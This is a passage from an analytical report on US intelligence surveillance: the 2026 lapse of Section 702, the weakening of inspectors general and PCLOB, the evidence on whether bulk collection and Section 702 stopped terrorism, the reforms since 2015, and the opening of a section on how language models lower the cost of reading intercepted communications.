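Collection continued because Congress had written a transition clause for this situation. Under this clause, any order, authorisation or directive already issued under Section 702 "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration", which is 17 March 2027 for the certifications approved in March. The Congressional Research Service notes that the old rules still apply to this collection and that the FISA court still supervises it.

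Some members feared that companies would stop cooperating. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, called the lapse "uncharted territory" and warned that the stored data would go out of date. The clause addresses most of this concern. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing by an opponent of renewal without reform, says that the clause keeps the companies' protection from customers' lawsuits and that a company that ignores a valid directive risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day. The briefing relies on the order that forced Yahoo to comply in 2008, and says that Congress has strengthened the clause since.

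The precedent is good but not perfect. The 2008 ruling concerned the differently worded transition clause of an earlier law, and the court of review upheld the ruling without discussing whether the FISA court still had jurisdiction. Roll Call reported in July that nobody had yet tested the present clause in court. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept a risk it could have removed by passing an extension.

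The transition clause also reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a bill. On the day of the failed vote, Speaker Johnson warned of "a serious calamity on our shores", and the House then left for a recess of more than a week. By mid-July, Roll Call found, members had moved on to other business. The deadline had pressured members only while they believed collection would stop. Once it continued without the statute, supporters lost their most effective argument for passing a bill quickly, and critics had not ended any surveillance by letting the law expire.

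Two senior Republicans had also looked for a way around the sunset. On 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify which targets they might lose and how else they could collect on them. The senators also asked that the agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would have to either rely on collection abroad or revive the claim of presidential power that Bush's lawyers made in 2001. No such order has become public.

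The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director of national intelligence in late July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). That removed the Democrats' original objection to Pulte but did not produce a deal. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law and is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, warned that if Congress waited until the new year, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the NDAA, as leaders had done in 2023.

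The attorney general, the CIA director and Clayton wrote to Congress in support of renewing Section 702. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not restored the law by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The latest reports, from mid-November, left it unclear whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

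### What inspectors general can do

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The office can demand documents, interview staff and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a programme or punish anyone. The heads of the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies can block some investigations on national security grounds, provided they tell Congress.

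Inspectors general produced much of what the public knows about Stellar Wind and the FBI's national security letters. They were most useful when they could check a practice against a written rule. After Glenn Fine reported on the exigent letters in 2007, the FBI banned them. The NSA's inspector general found improper searches of upstream data, which led the agency to cut back that collection in 2017. Such audits were much less useful against practices that a court had approved.

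Inspectors general also declined some requests from senators. In 2012 Wyden and Udall asked how many people in the United States had had their communications reviewed under Section 702. The intelligence community's inspector general passed on the NSA's answer that the agency's inspector general lacked the capacity to estimate the number, and that trying would itself violate Americans' privacy. The privacy objection had some substance, because officials would have had to look more closely at messages to find out who had sent them. But Congress therefore had no estimate when it voted on renewal that December.

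On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, whose department includes the NSA, but not the Justice Department's. The law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the officials, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

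### PCLOB after the removals of 2025

PCLOB has a broader remit than an inspector general. Congress asked it to balance counterterrorism against privacy, so it can say that a programme is lawful but unwise, or that the courts have misread a statute. Its members and staff can see classified records, but the board can only advise. It is also easy to disable, because it needs three of its five members for a quorum and no more than three may belong to one party.

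The board has often been unable to work. Congress made it independent in 2007, but its seats were then empty until August 2012, and the Senate confirmed its first full-time chairman in May 2013, a few weeks before the Verizon order leaked. It had therefore published nothing on the phone records programme while it was secret. The board lost its quorum again from early 2017 until October 2018. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes emails showing that the board's staff of about eight had been preparing for that loss since 2016.

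On 21 January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump removed them. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during his first term. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the aim was to "deny the Board a quorum" and keep Congress from learning how the administration treated privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

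The case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the phone records programme in 2009. In May 2025 he ruled that Congress had created an independent board whose members the president could remove only for good cause, and he ordered the two men reinstated. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. Its judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can remove senior officials at will unless a statute clearly limits that power, and PCLOB's statute does not. The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission.

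The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported. The ruling badly weakens the two men's case, though in November the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with them. Even a victory might not revive the board, because Felten's term had already ended and the law let him stay on only until January 2026. LeBlanc could serve until 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

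The board still publishes staff reports. In October 2024, before the removals, its members adopted a policy that lets staff continue and release their work as long as one member remains. Williams said in February 2025 that this put the board in a stronger position than in earlier periods without a quorum.

The reports reflect the change in membership, however. In September 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended requiring FISA court approval for FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data, while Williams and the other Republican dissented. The April 2026 staff report raised the opposite concern, that FBI agents might now be searching too little and missing threats. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the ACLU dismissed the report as the product of a single member, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for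 Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". The staff may be right about the searches. But the board's earlier reports carried weight partly because members from both parties had argued over them and published their dissents, and in April 2026 the board had no second member who could dissent.

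## Did the surveillance work as a defence against terrorism?

Members of Congress and FISA court judges renewed these programmes largely because officials told them that the surveillance was stopping attacks. The evidence for that claim is much stronger for some programmes than for others. Reviewers with access to secret files found that Section 702 had helped expose dozens of terrorist plots and suspects, but that the bulk phone records had produced almost nothing the FBI could not have obtained another way. Stellar Wind, the secret programme that came before both, gave the FBI a few useful leads and many more that led nowhere.

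### The FBI's check on Stellar Wind tips

Most of the tips that the NSA sent the FBI under Stellar Wind were phone numbers and email addresses one or two steps away from a suspected terrorist's. In January 2006, a month after The New York Times exposed part of the programme, the FBI tried to measure what the tips had achieved. About thirty analysts spent a week tracing a random sample of those received between October 2001 and December 2005. They looked for tips that had made a "significant contribution", which meant that a tip had led to one of three results:

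- the identification of a terrorist
- the deportation of a suspected terrorist from the United States
- the recruitment of an informant who could report on terrorists.

A tip did not count as significant just because it led to an investigation. By this test, 1.2 per cent of the tips were significant, according to the Offices of the Inspectors General. The FBI then checked every tip that came from email metadata between August 2004 and January 2006 and found none that were significant, although many of the resulting investigations were still open.

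The 1.2 per cent figure could be too low. FBI staff had discarded 28 per cent of the sampled tips before they reached a field office, and field offices had recorded no result for another 22 per cent. The analysts counted all of these as insignificant. Leaving them out would double the rate to about 2.4 per cent. The figure could also be too high, because several of the successful tips concerned investigations that the FBI already had under way.

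The FBI's leaders concluded, partly from this study, that the programme was "of value". Robert Mueller, the director, told the auditors that a low success rate was not enough reason to dismiss a programme. One good tip could justify a hundred bad ones if it exposed a bomb maker. But the auditors had trouble finding such cases, and officials at different agencies kept naming the same few. The NSA had recommended one investigation as a success story, but the FBI's Counterterrorism Division told the auditors that the tips had played no part in it. The auditors thought the tips might have influenced it indirectly. The Justice Department's inspector general judged that Stellar Wind had helped in some cases but generally played "a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

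The bad tips also did harm, because they led agents to look up the people behind the numbers and interview some of them. Agents often recorded where a person worked, where they had travelled and who their relatives were, and the FBI generally kept this information even after clearing the person.

Secrecy made the tips less useful. Most agents did not know where the tips came from or why the NSA suspected the foreign number, so they could not decide which to pursue first. One FBI manager summed up the field offices' feedback to the NSA as "You're sending us garbage." At the CIA, too few working analysts had clearance to see the programme's reports, and officials described many of the reports as vague.

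### The claim of 54 plots

On 18 June 2013, two weeks after the Verizon order leaked, Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House intelligence committee that the exposed programmes had helped prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events". He soon put the number at 54, and several politicians repeated it as the number of attacks stopped. The NSA's own breakdown was much more modest, especially for the phone records.

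| What officials said about the cases | Number |
|---|---:|
| All cases in which either programme helped | 54 |
| Disrupted plots | 42 |
| Support for terrorists, such as sending money | 12 |
| Cases in which Section 702 contributed | 53 |
| Cases with a connection to the United States | 13 |
| Cases with a US connection in which phone records contributed | 12 |
| Cases that might have failed without the phone records | 1 or 2 |

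The last figure emerged only when senators questioned NSA officials. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had read the classified list and said at a July 2013 hearing that it did not show the phone records had helped stop dozens of plots, or even several. The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, replied that one case came close to depending on them. In October, Alexander agreed with Leahy that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had a link to the United States.

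The officials had described four of the cases in public. One supposedly involved a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, but prosecutors never charged anyone with planning that attack. Judge Pauley still relied on the government's examples in December 2013 when he wrote that the effectiveness of bulk collection "cannot be seriously disputed". Eleven days earlier, Judge Leon had noted that the government could not cite one instance in which analysing the bulk records had stopped an imminent attack.

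### The subway plot and the San Diego hijacker

*Connecting the Dots* (Erwin, 2014) used court records and official inquiries to test the two examples that officials cited most often. The first was the case of Najibullah Zazi, who trained in Pakistan and planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009.

On 6 and 7 September the NSA, using Section 702, intercepted coded emails between Zazi and an associate in Pakistan. The FBI opened an investigation on the 7th and began watching his home in Denver that evening. Early on the 9th he set off for New York in a rental car, and the authorities followed him. The FBI did not give his phone number to the NSA until that night, when the NSA's records linked him to Adis Medunjanin, another of the plotters. By then, FBI analysts had connected the two men through airline records showing that they had left Newark on the same flight in August 2008,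 and an informant had probably linked them too.

The search gave the FBI its first information about Medunjanin's phone number. But Erwin concluded that the emails were the critical lead and that the FBI would have stopped the plot even without the phone records.

The second example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. While living in San Diego in 2000, he phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA intercepted the calls but did not realise they came from the United States. Officials argued that a database of American phone records would have shown this. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the calls were made, told senators in 2006 that Stellar Wind would almost certainly have located al-Mihdhar and another hijacker.

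But the agencies had other chances to find al-Mihdhar. The CIA knew by early 2000 that he belonged to al-Qaeda and had an American visa, but it did not tell the FBI until shortly before the attacks. He rented a room from an FBI informant and seems to have made some of the calls from the informant's home. The 9/11 Commission, the main official inquiry, listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the attack through al-Mihdhar and his associate. The NSA's collection was not among them, though a congressional inquiry did treat the untraced calls as a missed lead. The database could therefore have helped, but only if the agencies had acted on its results more effectively than on what they already knew.

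### Basaaly Moalin

Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, was the one suspect whom the phone records arguably helped to identify. In 2007 the NSA searched its database for contacts of a number linked to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and found an indirect connection to Moalin's phone. The FBI had investigated him in 2003 and found no link to terrorism. After the NSA's tip, it opened a new case and tapped his phone. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of supporting al-Shabaab.

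Moalin sent the group $8,500 in 2007 and 2008, according to New America, a Washington think tank. He was not planning an attack. New America also found that the FBI waited about two months after the tip before starting the wiretap. That delay weakens the argument that ordinary requests to phone companies were too slow and that investigators therefore needed a central database.

PCLOB thought that the FBI "may have discovered" Basaaly Moalin without the NSA's help. emptywheel's *Are Even the Basaaly Moalin Claims Falling Apart Now?* (2014) points out that this could mean either that the FBI might have found him without that help or that it perhaps did so. David Medine, the board's chairman, used the weaker "might have been discovered" in testimony two weeks later.

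The appeals judges who ruled against the programme's legality in 2020 also examined the classified file. They found that the evidence at Moalin's trial did not come from the phone records, and that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record". The phone records may therefore have contributed less to the Moalin case, the programme's best example, than Congress had heard.

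### What the outside reviews found

After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama appointed five outside experts, the President's Review Group, to examine the NSA's surveillance. The group, which had access to classified information, reported in December 2013 that the phone records had been "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained the useful ones in time with ordinary court orders.

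PCLOB reached a similar conclusion a month later. Medine told Congress that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to the outcome. The board also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. The records had mostly supplied extra leads about people investigators already suspected, and those leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The records had also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

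New America instead used public sources to try to establish how investigations began into 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism or otherwise linked to it since the 2001 attacks. Its researchers traced at most 1.8 per cent of the cases to the bulk phone records and 4.4 per cent to Section 702. Informants, tips from relatives and communities, and ordinary police work accounted for many more. But the researchers could not tell how more than a quarter of the investigations had started, and public court files are especially likely to omit the NSA's role, so the Section 702 figure is probably too low. The phone records figure is less affected, because PCLOB saw the classified evidence and still found very little.

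### The insurance argument

Defenders of the phone records programme objected to judging it by the number of plots it had stopped. Rachel Brand, who dissented from PCLOB's recommendation to end it, wrote that its usefulness "may not be fully realized until we face another large-scale terrorist plot". Analysts might then need to search several companies' records within hours. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, signed the Review Group's report but argued that the programme needed to succeed only once to be invaluable. On this view, the programme was worth keeping as insurance against a large attack, even if years passed without it stopping one.

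The argument is correct that a short record can prove little. If the programme would stop one major attack every twenty years on average, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance of it stopping none in seven years, which is roughly the length of court-approved collection that PCLOB reviewed.

The programme is useful as insurance only if it would help investigators when a serious plot arises. The Zazi case was such a plot during the programme's lifetime, and the phone records added little to an investigation that was already moving quickly. Officials could also use the insurance argument to justify keeping bank records, medical files or any other large collection that might someday contain a clue. Medine cited the 9/11 Commission's view that the government must show that a power "actually materially enhances security" if it wants to keep it.

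Defenders also stressed the value of ruling out a threat. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), Brand said that if a plot was discovered abroad and the phone records showed no American accomplices, officials might avoid grounding every aircraft in the country. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called this the "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, he said, analysts had used the NSA's tools to check whether the bombers had a further plot involving New York. Hayden thought Stellar Wind had similarly helped to show that the United States had fewer terrorist cells than officials had feared.

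PCLOB's other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, added that the records helped investigators check intelligence from other sources and decide whom to examine first. The majority accepted that ruling out an American connection could save time, but doubted that this justified collecting the whole country's records.

Press reports in February 2014 also suggested that the NSA was by then collecting perhaps 30 per cent of American call records. Medine would not confirm the figure in public. If the figure was right, the database could still produce leads, but a search that found no American contacts was weak evidence that none existed, because most calls were missing.

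### The stronger case for Section 702

Some critics of the phone programme thought Section 702 worked well. Erwin saw "little question" that it was effective, and the Review Group accepted that it played an important part in preventing attacks.

The best public evidence comes from PCLOB's 2014 review, which examined classified accounts of specific cases. Section 702 provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot in about thirty cases and supported an existing investigation in about twenty. The cases led to well over a hundred arrests. About fifteen of the cases had a connection to the United States, and about forty concerned only people and plots abroad. At the time, more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702.

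The agencies chose which cases to show the board, so these numbers do not measure how often the surveillance produced nothing. They are still far better than anything the board found for the phone records, probably because of what each programme collected. Most of the Section 702 cases began with a person whom analysts already knew or suspected. The messages collected could reveal a plan, while a phone record can only show that two numbers were in contact.

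Section 702 should be compared with individual court orders, since the government could have used them to obtain some of the same messages. PCLOB thought that having to show probable cause for every target would have prevented much of the collection. The case of Zazi's associate in Pakistan shows why it is useful to be able to watch a foreign contact before anyone knows about a plot in the United States.

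In 2023 PCLOB's members again agreed that Section 702 was highly valuable, but they split over whether the FBI should need court approval to search the collected data for information about Americans. The three Democrats favoured the requirement and thought officials had shown little benefit from most of these searches. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, considered the searches vital for connecting foreign plotters to people in the United States. They feared the requirement would destroy the part of the programme that did most to prevent attacks at home. The programme's overall success does not settle that dispute, because the NSA can follow a foreign target whether or not the FBI needs approval to search for an American.

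The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702. This is good evidence that analysts depend on the programme, but it is even less useful for judging whether the surveillance worked against terrorism, because the briefing also covers foreign governments, weapons and cyberattacks. The figure does not show how many attacks the surveillance prevented, or whether the same information was available elsewhere.

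### Why programmes survived without proof

Success is hard to measure partly because investigations combine many sources. FBI agents told the auditors that they could not say whether a case would have failed without a Stellar Wind tip. A successful intervention can also remove the evidence that it was needed. A 2007 FBI briefing document argued that officials should count plots "that never formed" because investigators had disrupted the people involved. Investigators may well have prevented plots this way, but nobody can count them.

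The agencies made the problem worse by keeping poor records. Until October 2004 the FBI did not require field offices to report what happened to Stellar Wind tips. The CIA had no system for tracking whether the programme's reports had helped. Mueller said that to measure a programme's effect, investigators would need to label each lead and follow it through a case. Cook, who wanted to keep the phone records programme, recommended that the agencies develop such measures and periodically review each programme's value.

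Surveillance programmes could be renewed without evidence that they worked. The FISA court's judges decided whether collection was lawful, and they gave great weight to sworn statements that it was vital. Members of Congress heard about successes from the agencies that wanted to keep the powers, but the details that might have exposed a weak example were secret. According to Rappler, Brand warned that the public would blame the intelligence agencies for failing to prevent the next attack. Officials would get little credit for ending a useless programme and could lose their careers if an attack came soon afterwards.

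Demanding evidence could make a difference, as it did with the bulk collection of internet metadata. Officials had told Congress and the FISA court that the programme was important, and Senators Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 asking them to prove it. The NSA closed the programme that year, and the senators later said that the officials had been unable to prove its importance. The phone records programme, which officials had defended in similar terms, continued until 2015.

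## Did the reforms reverse the expansion?

The reforms reversed parts of the expansion, and some of the cuts have lasted for years. The NSA no longer collects Americans' phone records in bulk, and it has stopped using Section 702 to collect emails that merely mention a target's address. FBI staff ran 94 per cent fewer searches for Americans in 2025 than in 2022. But surveillance under Section 702 kept growing, and agencies can buy some similar data or collect it abroad, where most of these limits do not apply.

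### The phone records system that replaced bulk collection

President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015. It left phone records with the phone companies and required the government to name a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, when requesting them. Congress applied the same requirement to pen registers and national security letters. Officials therefore could not rebuild the bulk phone records programme under a related law, as they had when they moved Stellar Wind's collection under the FISA court's authority.

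Suppose the NSA suspected that a man in Ohio was working for a foreign terrorist group. Under the new system, the government had to give a FISA judge specific facts linking his phone number to the group, and the judge decided whether they were sufficient. NSA officials had previously decided this themselves. If the judge agreed, the phone companies searched their own records and sent the NSA the records of the man's calls, with new ones every day, for up to 180 days. The NSA could then send the companies the numbers he had been in contact with and receive those numbers' call records too, but it could not repeat the step for the new numbers that appeared in them. In an emergency, the attorney general could authorize the collection before a judge ruled.

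Even with a two-hop limit, the NSA collected a great many call records. It received more than 151 million in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB's 2020 review of the system. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers but came from only 11 targets, according to FCW, a trade publication on government technology. That is about 1.7 million numbers per target, far more than the 25,000 people Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell had expected a two-hop search to reach. A target can be a group with many phones, and the record totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. Even so, the figures fit Mutchler's warning about hop limits.

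The NSA also had trouble with the quality of the data, which the companies had created for their own business purposes. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the new system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no authority to hold and it could not separate these from the rest. It had used numbers from the faulty records to make second-hop requests, so an error in the first set could bring in the call records of people with no connection to a target. Members of PCLOB credited the NSA with considerable effort to fix such errors, but the errors kept recurring.

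The NSA suspended the system in 2019. PCLOB reported in February 2020 that the system had cost more than $100 million over three years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. Agents looked into a person after one of them but took no further action, and the other led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the power permanently, as FCW reported, although senior members of both parties wanted to end it.

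### What lapsed in March 2020

The power to run the phone records system expired on 15 March 2020 with the rest of the expanded Section 215. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal bill, but the effort collapsed that May after President Trump threatened a veto. He was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, a dispute that had little to do with phone or business records.

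For new investigations, the law on business records went back to its narrow 1998 version, which covers only a few kinds of business and requires specific facts about the person whose records the FBI wants. Two wiretap powers lapsed at the same time. One let agents keep listening to a target who kept changing phones. The other covered foreigners suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a group, and officials said they had never used it.

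The broad version of the business-records power still applies to investigations and offences that began before 15 March 2020. ODNI counted six orders for business records in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, and found none that relied on the restored 1998 wording. The three orders in 2025 brought in records involving 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, about fifty times as many as the six orders in 2023. The exception should matter less as old cases close, though an investigation of a long-lived terrorist group could stay open for decades.

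The FBI also still has national security letters, which is probably one reason why it has managed without the 1998 power.

### The end of "about" collection

When the NSA stopped collecting messages "about" a target in 2017, it also lost some messages to and from targets, and officials said publicly that they accepted the loss.

Congress's 2018 renewal still let the government restart the practice with the FISA court's approval after thirty days' notice to Congress, or sooner in an emergency if it told the committees within seven days. Critics wanted Congress to remove that option, and RISAA did so in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FISA court had approved the practice in secret in 2008, but restarting it would now require a new act of Congress.

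This is the most secure of the cuts because it became stricter over time. But the ban applies only to Section 702 and does not limit what the NSA may collect from cables abroad under Executive Order 12333.

### The fall in FBI searches for Americans

The reforms' best-measured success is the drop in FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans, which followed the improper searches of 2020 and 2021. Each ODNI figure covers the twelve months ending November 30.

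| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---:|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | First year shown |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Up 248 per cent |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Down 96 per cent |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52 per cent |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90 per cent |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34 per cent |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point because a single investigation, into foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure, accounted for most of that year's increase. The totals also do not show how many people the FBI searched for. One American might have a name, a passport number and several email addresses, each of which counts separately. The FBI can also run many searches together as a "batch job", and if one term relates to an American, the FBI counts every search in the batch.

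The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered in RISAA, traces the first big drop in searches to two changes the FBI made in 2021. In June it began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Later that year it changed its software to leave out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it.

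Batch searches had been a major source of violations, because one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. Justice Department lawyers found tens of thousands of these improper searches between 2019 and 2021. They have found two since September 2023, when the FBI extended the approval rule to batches of any size.

The FBI needed several attempts to make its staff explain their searches. From 2019, staff had to give a reason for searching for an American, but they could pick one from a list. The FISA court doubted that this was effective, and in 2021 the FBI told staff to write the reason in their own words before opening the results. Some then found ways to read results without entering a reason. Since September 2023, staff have had to write the reason before running the search.

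RISAA turned several of these internal rules into law and added others. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search for an American, and the FBI has so far let only lawyers give that approval. The Justice Department had to audit every such search within 180 days. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general's staff that he had refused several of the politically sensitive searches that needed his approval. He said he refused some because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way.

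Searches became rarer, and a larger share of them met the legal standard. Of the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, about 9.4 per cent failed that standard in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022 and under 1 per cent in the year after RISAA. Most of the recent failures were slips such as misspelled search terms.

Nobody has worked out how much each reform contributed to the decline in searches, and the inspector general did not try. Witnesses suggested that staff were also searching less to avoid the paperwork, or because they were tired of audits or afraid of the penalties for repeated mistakes, which some called "FISA jail". Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that agents were now missing threats. But none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, and many searches return nothing anyway. The FISA court took a more favourable view in April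 2024, writing that the "striking" decline by itself showed less intrusion on Americans' privacy.

The rise in 2025 was small compared with the earlier falls, and the number was still far below the 2023 level. The FBI reported the increase in a March 2026 letter to Congress without explaining it, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The controls may not last. The inspector general could examine only one year of searches under RISAA and would not conclude that the problem was over. The duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026, and the government may now be auditing by choice. The FBI unit that checks searches had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. In 2025 the FBI abolished the senior position that led the unit's parent office and put the office under another division.

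### Searches missing from the count

The official figures omit an unknown number of searches. Until 2025, the FBI's software did not record a search when staff used the filter that picks out a target's contacts, so the 5,518 searches reported for 2024 exclude every use of the filter. The FBI's rebuilt tool logs each use. Part of the rise in 2025 could therefore come from searches that previously went uncounted, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

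Justice Department lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches would have met the legal standard, because each one used a filter to narrow an earlier search that had already met it. But they had no records to check this against. The FISA court's unpublished opinion of March 2026 reportedly concerns similar filters at several agencies.

The official compliance rate of 98.9 per cent, published in ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), also leaves out searches for Americans that FBI staff wrongly labelled as searches for foreigners. The lawyers examined about 11,000 searches that the FBI had marked as concerning foreigners and found that 66, or 0.6 per cent, were for US persons. One employee working from outdated guidance had run 37 of them. Simple mislabelling therefore looks like a minor problem, but the sample cannot show how often staff used the filter.

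The fall was also confined to the FBI. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023, 7,845 in 2024 and 7,724 in 2025. Their 2025 total was slightly higher than the FBI's. ODNI attributes such changes to intelligence needs, and there is no public evidence that these agencies took over searches the FBI had given up.

### Buying data and collecting it abroad

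A limit on one kind of collection achieves less if an agency can get the same information another way. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. But many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell that information. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what phone companies may give the government but does not stop brokers from selling data to the government.

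The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to data it had bought. Its analysts had searched Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. The NSA's director told Wyden in December 2023 that his agency bought records of internet traffic, including connections that began and ended in the United States. The records showed which computers had been in contact but not what they sent each other. He said the NSA did not buy location data from phones it knew to be in the country.

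Agencies argue that they should be free to buy any data that a company or foreign government can buy. Critics answer that the US government, unlike a foreign company, can arrest people, and that the purchases let officials get data without a judge's approval. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for much of this data, but the Senate never took up the bill.

These purchases do not prove that agencies were replacing powers they had lost. Nobody has shown, for example, that the NSA bought call records after its phone system closed in 2019. There is better evidence of replacement through collection abroad. According to an NSA inspector general's report, described by the New York Times in November 2015, the agency closed its bulk internet metadata programme in 2011 partly because other authorities could meet some of the same needs. These included Section 702 and overseas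 collection, whose data NSA analysts had been allowed to use since late 2010 to trace contacts through Americans. Wyden and Udall may still have been right that officials could not prove the old programme's value, but the analysis continued after this court-supervised source was closed.

The rules on collection abroad have since been loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2017 the outgoing Obama administration let the NSA share raw data gathered under Executive Order 12333 with the other intelligence agencies, which had previously received it only after NSA staff screened it. In October 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to apply new privacy safeguards to foreigners as well as Americans and created a way for people in approved countries to seek redress. A later president can withdraw such an order without asking Congress. The government publishes no count of Americans'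 messages collected abroad, so outsiders cannot tell how much this collection offset the cuts at home.

### Do emergency powers only grow?

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers persist in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of American government through two world wars and the Depression. He described a "ratchet" in which government expands during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new programmes defend them, court rulings from the crisis remain as precedents, and the public gets used to a larger government.

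Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors who favour giving presidents wide discretion in emergencies, rejected the ratchet argument that each emergency permanently reduces civil liberties. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they pointed out that Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, ended after the Civil War, and that Americans had far broader civil liberties in 2001 than in 1861. They also doubted that anyone had shown why the political forces that expand a power could not later reduce it. They argued that people may keep a power after an emergency because it proved useful.

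The reforms reversed some of the expansion, so this record contradicts the claim that emergency powers only grow. Bulk collection of phone records ended, its replacement ended four years later, and part of the law on business records returned to its 1998 wording. These reversals are consistent with Higgs's argument, since he expected some retreat after every crisis, but Section 702 is much better evidence for it. Section 702 began as a replacement for a temporary programme against terrorism, and the number of its targets almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2025. The 2024 law that restricted FBI searches also added drugs to the purposes of Section 702 and extended it to more companies.

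Posner and Vermeule can answer that Congress kept Section 702 because it worked and dropped phone records collection because it did not. PCLOB's findings on the two programmes mostly support this answer. The expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 supports their case less, because collection continued and the dispute was largely about who would control it.

Their explanation also depends on people finding out whether a power is useful. The NSA collected phone records in bulk for fourteen years, and for most of that time neither the public nor most members of Congress knew enough to ask whether the programme was useful. Congress ended it two years after Snowden's leak. The replacement system was public from the start and subject to annual statistical reporting, and the NSA chose to abandon it after less than four years.

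## What has AI already changed about surveillance?

For most of its history the NSA has collected far more than its analysts could read. This shortage of readers gave most people some practical privacy, although no law guaranteed that the rest would go unread. Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, are removing that shortage because they can read, translate and summarise messages far faster and much more cheaply than people can.

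### The cost of reading everything

Older software could match an email address, find a keyword or map who had called whom, but a person had to read a message to learn what it meant. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, so an analyst could give it a year of a target's Arabic messages and ask for every mention of a money transfer, with translations and the names of the people involved. The model might recognise a transfer that the writers called "the wedding gift", which a keyword search would miss. It could then look for the same people in travel or phone records.

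The example below uses ODNI's figure of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. Everything else in it is an assumption, including the prices and the 100 messages a day that each target sends and receives.

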